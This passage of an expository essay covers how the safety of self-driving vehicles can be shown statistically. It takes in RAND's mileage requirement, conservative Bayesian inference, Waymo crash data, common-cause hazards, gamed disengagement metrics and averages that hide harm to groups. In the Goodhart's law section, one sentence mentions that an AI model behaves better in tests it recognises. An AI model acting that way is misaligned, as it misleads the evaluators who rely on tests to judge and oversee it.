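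Developers who fix each fault they find and extrapolate the improvement may still need an impractical amount of testing. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from experimental data on a program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as testers removed bugs. If the trend continued, the program would be reliable enough after testers removed 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

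Littlewood and Strigini found a similar slowdown in a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures get fixed early, so each later fix removes less of the danger. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how bad that fault might be.

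Littlewood and Strigini argue that such strict requirements are worthwhile. They calculate that a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours still leaves a 10% chance of at least one in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and this is for one system among many on board. The limit is therefore reasonable. But a 10% chance implies about 100 million flying hours, so even 30 years without such a failure would show only that the rate was probably below 30 times the limit.

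### 275 million miles

Human drivers fail much more often than a flight-control system may, so a comparison with them ought to be easier. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far self-driving vehicles would have to go without a death to show that they were no deadlier than American traffic. The benchmark was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. For 95% confidence, the chance of such a clean record at the benchmark rate must be 5%:

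n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

The figure of 275 million miles is correct, and a hundred vehicles driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. The requirement depends heavily on the benchmark death rate, though. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) gives a later American rate of one death per 74 million miles, which would require 222 million miles, and a British rate of one per 192 million, which would require 575 million. With the original benchmark, a single death would raise the requirement to 435 million miles.

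*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises a different RAND figure, the 5 billion miles needed to demonstrate a 20% improvement on human drivers, because it relies on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection does not affect the 275 million miles, which comes from the exact probability of no deaths. It has little effect on the 5 billion either, since about 43 deaths would be expected over that distance, enough for the approximation to be tolerably accurate.

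Kalra and Paddock called the task impossible before release, at a time when Google's test fleet had driven 1.3 million miles. In September 2026 Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, reported that it had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June. It was adding about 50 million miles a quarter, so it must have passed 275 million in July.

This does not settle the matter of deaths. The calculation needs a record without any, and Waymo does not publish deaths as a separate category. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically meaningful comparison and puts deaths in the same category as serious injuries. For less severe harm there is now plenty of data. These are approximate figures from Waymo for the 220.6 million miles up to March 2026:

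| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 860 | 155 | 82% fewer |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 81 | 6 | 93% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 50 | 3 | 94% fewer |
| Head-on, with an airbag deployed | 11 | 8 | not statistically significant |

If Waymo's vehicles were as dangerous as human drivers, about 50 serious crashes would be expected, and the chance of seeing three or fewer would be far below one in a billion. Waymo makes the comparison itself, and the human figures have weaknesses, such as injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. But the crash reports are compulsory and public, and no plausible error in the benchmark could explain so large a difference.

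So the claim that the vehicles injure fewer people than human drivers do on the same city streets has passed a severe test. The data can't yet test a claim about deaths alone. They also can't test claims about freeways, which the comparison leaves out, or about the newest software, because the totals combine every version. Waymo says its claim to be "safe enough" comes from its safety case before release, and that it uses the crash data to check the process afterwards. This order seems right, since somebody has to decide whether to release a version before it has any crash record.

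### Adding what engineers already know

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes a message in which Lorenzo Strigini defends RAND's conclusion for cases where driving without accidents is the *only* evidence. A developer normally has other evidence too, and conservative Bayesian inference is a way to give credit for it.

Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a prior probability for every possible death rate. Nobody really has such detailed beliefs, so people often choose a mathematically convenient curve, which can largely determine the answer when there have been few or no deaths. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, ask for much less. The assessor states a confidence θ that the death rate per mile is no higher than an engineering goal ε. Countless prior distributions fit that statement, and the method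 uses whichever one gives the least confidence in the claim.

Suppose the claim is that the death rate is at most p, where p is higher than ε, and the vehicles have driven n miles without a death. The theorem then says that confidence in the claim is at least:

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

The least favourable assumption is that the vehicle either only just meets the goal or has a death rate slightly above p. A vehicle that barely fails the claim is the hardest to rule out with a clean record, because a much more dangerous one would probably have killed someone by now.

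In the worked example, p is RAND's benchmark, the goal is 100 times lower and the assessor is 90% confident that the vehicle meets it. The odds on the claim start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence. Driving n miles without a death multiplies the odds by about e^(n(p − ε)), so:

n = ln(19/9) / (p − ε) = 0.747 / 0.0000000108 ≈ 69 million miles

That is a quarter of RAND's figure. An assessor with less initial confidence gets a very different answer:

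| Confidence beforehand that the vehicle meets the goal | Miles without a death for 95% confidence in the claim | Confidence after 270 million miles without a death |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 67% |
| 50% | 273 million | 95% |
| 90% | 69 million | 99.4% |

Somebody who starts out about 50% confident that the vehicles meet the goal needs roughly the test distance RAND calculated, and a sceptic needs more. The method therefore reduces the testing required only if the developer has earlier evidence to justify greater initial confidence. It also cannot support a claim stricter than the goal, however far the vehicles drive.

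After one death, the general version of the theorem raises the required mileage from 69 million to about 1.6 billion. The least favourable assumption is now that any vehicle meeting the goal is almost perfect, which would mean the death almost certainly came from a vehicle that fails the claim. In the example, "almost perfect" means one death in 10^15 miles, the lowest rate treated as possible. If the lowest possible rate were one in 100 billion miles, the requirement would be about 710 million miles. The requirement therefore depends on a number that hardly anyone could justify, a sort of problem the method was supposed to avoid. Zhao and colleagues defend the stricter requirement as being in the interest of public safety.

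A record that includes failures may also not show which kinds occurred. In that case, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* recommends calculating the confidence for each possibility and using the lowest.

The prior confidence is therefore very important, and it must not come from the same miles, or they would be counted twice. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simulations and, above all, on a separate safety system that can bring the vehicle to a safe stop without relying on machine learning. Such a system can be simple enough to verify by conventional methods. An assessor can't claim that the driving software as a whole is free of faults. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) contrasts simple protection software, which might contain no faults, with the software of a self-driving vehicle,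 which will certainly have some.

Before a vehicle has driven on public roads, being 90% sure that it is a hundred times safer than a human driver is bold. Zhao and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to justify strong enough confidence for the safety levels that people want. The safety case should at least state this confidence as a claim with its own evidence. Parts of that claim can have indicators. For example, one emergency-stop failure in 1,000 attempts is frequent enough to measure on a test track, unlike one death in nine billion miles.

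### Data from one place used for another

Both RAND's calculation and the theorem assume that the future will be like the past. Waymo's results show how much safety can depend on the city. Its vehicles had 90% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark in San Francisco and 62% fewer in Los Angeles. Anyone who applied San Francisco's reduction to Los Angeles would have expected 0.23 injury crashes per million miles there, but the actual rate was 0.91, nearly four times as high.

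Waymo's own crash rate differed much less between the two cities (0.70 and 0.91). Most of the discrepancy comes from human drivers, who have three times as many injury crashes per mile in San Francisco. In this case, the vehicle's own rate would have been a better guide to the new city than its advantage over human drivers, but this may not hold elsewhere.

Results from a small amount of local data can look more impressive than they are. Waymo's table shows 100% fewer serious crashes in Atlanta, where the vehicles had driven 5.4 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 1.2 such crashes over that distance, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have none 29% of the time. Los Angeles also had none, but the expected number there was about eight, so its result is much stronger evidence that the vehicles are safer than human drivers.

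Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that nobody knew how to describe the stress of one environment in a way that would predict a program's reliability in another. The method of Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues addresses this problem by giving winter driving partial credit toward a claim about summer. In their example, 200 summer scenarios without a failure give 84.4% confidence in the claim, and adding 1,000 winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%. More winter driving would add little confidence, because it cannot show whether summer is more dangerous than winter. For the same reason, a developer entering a new city eventually has to drive there.

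### Hazards that nobody measured

Some dangers don't show up in the data until they cause a disaster. Koopman and Widen mention a power cut that turns off the traffic signals, an overloaded mobile network and a botched software update. Any of these could affect hundreds of vehicles at once because every vehicle has the same computer driver, whereas human drivers don't all start making the same mistake at the same time.

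Suppose a fleet drives 200 million miles a year and never kills anyone in ordinary traffic, but a citywide failure causes crashes that kill 30 people once every ten years on average. The fleet then averages three deaths a year, or 1.5 per 100 million miles, which is worse than RAND's benchmark for human drivers. But there is a 74% chance that no such failure happens in the first three years. The fleet would then have driven 600 million miles without a death, and the rule of three would put its death rate below 0.5 per 100 million miles. The calculation is correct, but it wrongly assumes that each mile is independent of the others.

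Counts of collisions and deaths include harm from any cause, foreseen or not, but here they would not show the problem until 30 people had died, so it is better to use other evidence. Engineers can ask what all the vehicles have in common, decide what each should do when the signals or the network fail, and rehearse that response on a closed track. They can also limit the damage by sending each update to a few vehicles first. Measurement can still help, because small outages happen often enough for a developer to count how many vehicles stop in awkward places. A claim about large outages could then have an indicator based on the small ones.

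### Metrics that become targets

California requires companies that test self-driving vehicles on its roads to report disengagements, the occasions when control passes from the computer to the human driver. Zhao and colleagues analysed 51 months of Waymo's data, which contained 528 disengagements, and found that the median distance to the next one had risen to about 7,000 or 8,000 miles. They also warn that using such figures to measure safety would be misleading and would give companies a reason to improve the figures instead of the vehicles.

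A company can easily lower its disengagement rate by testing on easier roads or telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over. Suppose cautious drivers take over 20 times in 100,000 miles, and four of those takeovers prevent a crash. Told to wait longer, they take over eight times over the same distance, preventing three of the crashes but acting too late to prevent the fourth. Disengagements have fallen by 60%, but the company has had one more crash.

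This can happen without anyone cheating. Zhao and colleagues point out that as the software improves, drivers may trust it more and become less able to step in when they need to. Something similar happens when an AI model behaves better in tests that it recognises. A measure tends to stop being a good one once people treat it as a target, a general problem often called Goodhart's law.

A target does harm mainly when there is an easier way to reach it than making the vehicle safer, so the law does not rule out all indicators, even though every threshold in a safety case is a target of some sort. Crashes with injuries are a fairly robust metric in this respect, because companies are legally required to report them whoever was at fault. A company could still improve its rate by choosing quieter streets, which is one reason it matters that Waymo adjusts the human benchmark to the areas where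 its vehicles drive. For disengagements, a developer could replay each takeover in simulation and add the number that prevented a crash to the number of crashes that happened anyway, so that telling drivers to wait before taking over would not improve the total.

### Averages that hide harm to one group

Even a perfectly measured average can hide a pattern of harm that people would refuse to accept. Koopman and Widen imagine self-driving vehicles that halve road deaths, but every person they harm is a child getting on or off a school bus. In another example, pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but every remaining death happens because a vehicle rolled through a stop sign. They call reliance on such totals the "tyranny" of net risk. They want developers to show that their vehicles lower overall risk, do not shift danger onto vulnerable people, and do not drive in ways that would count as negligent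 in a human.

Comparison with the average car can also make automated driving look responsible for safety that comes from other equipment. Koopman and Widen describe a "risk subsidy", in which new cars with automatic emergency braking crash less than the older cars around them, and this hides the increase in crashes when automated driving is turned on. They cite Goodall's analysis of one automation feature, in which early adopters had an adjusted crash rate 11% higher with the feature on than with it off. The same vehicles still looked much safer than the average American car. The remedy is to compare each vehicle with itself, with the feature on and off, or at least with cars that have the same equipment.

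Halving road deaths saves thousands of lives, and developers rarely have to give up that gain to address a pattern in the deaths that remain. A pattern usually has a cause that engineers can find and fix, but a developer who reports only the total has less reason to look for it. If the only options were to accept the pattern or give up the gain, a defender of net risk could argue that giving up the gain would be perverse, and this would be hard to dispute.

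Separate indicators for each group deal with much of the problem. Waymo reports injury crashes down by 93% for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists, so its overall improvement does not come at the expense of any of these groups. Harm to smaller groups is harder to detect. Suppose a group accounts for 2% of injuries, and its risk triples while everyone else's halves. Total injuries would still fall by 45%. Over a distance in which human drivers would injure 50 people, they would injure one member of this group on average, and the fleet would injure three. But a fleet that was as dangerous to the group as human drivers would injure three or more of its members 8% of the time, so three injuries would not settle whether the group's risk had risen.

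For such groups, it's better to count behaviour than injuries. Vehicles meet stopped school buses far more often than they hit children, and a developer can claim that its vehicles never pass a stopped school bus while the red lights are flashing. A single recording of a vehicle doing so could refute that claim, even if no one was hurt.
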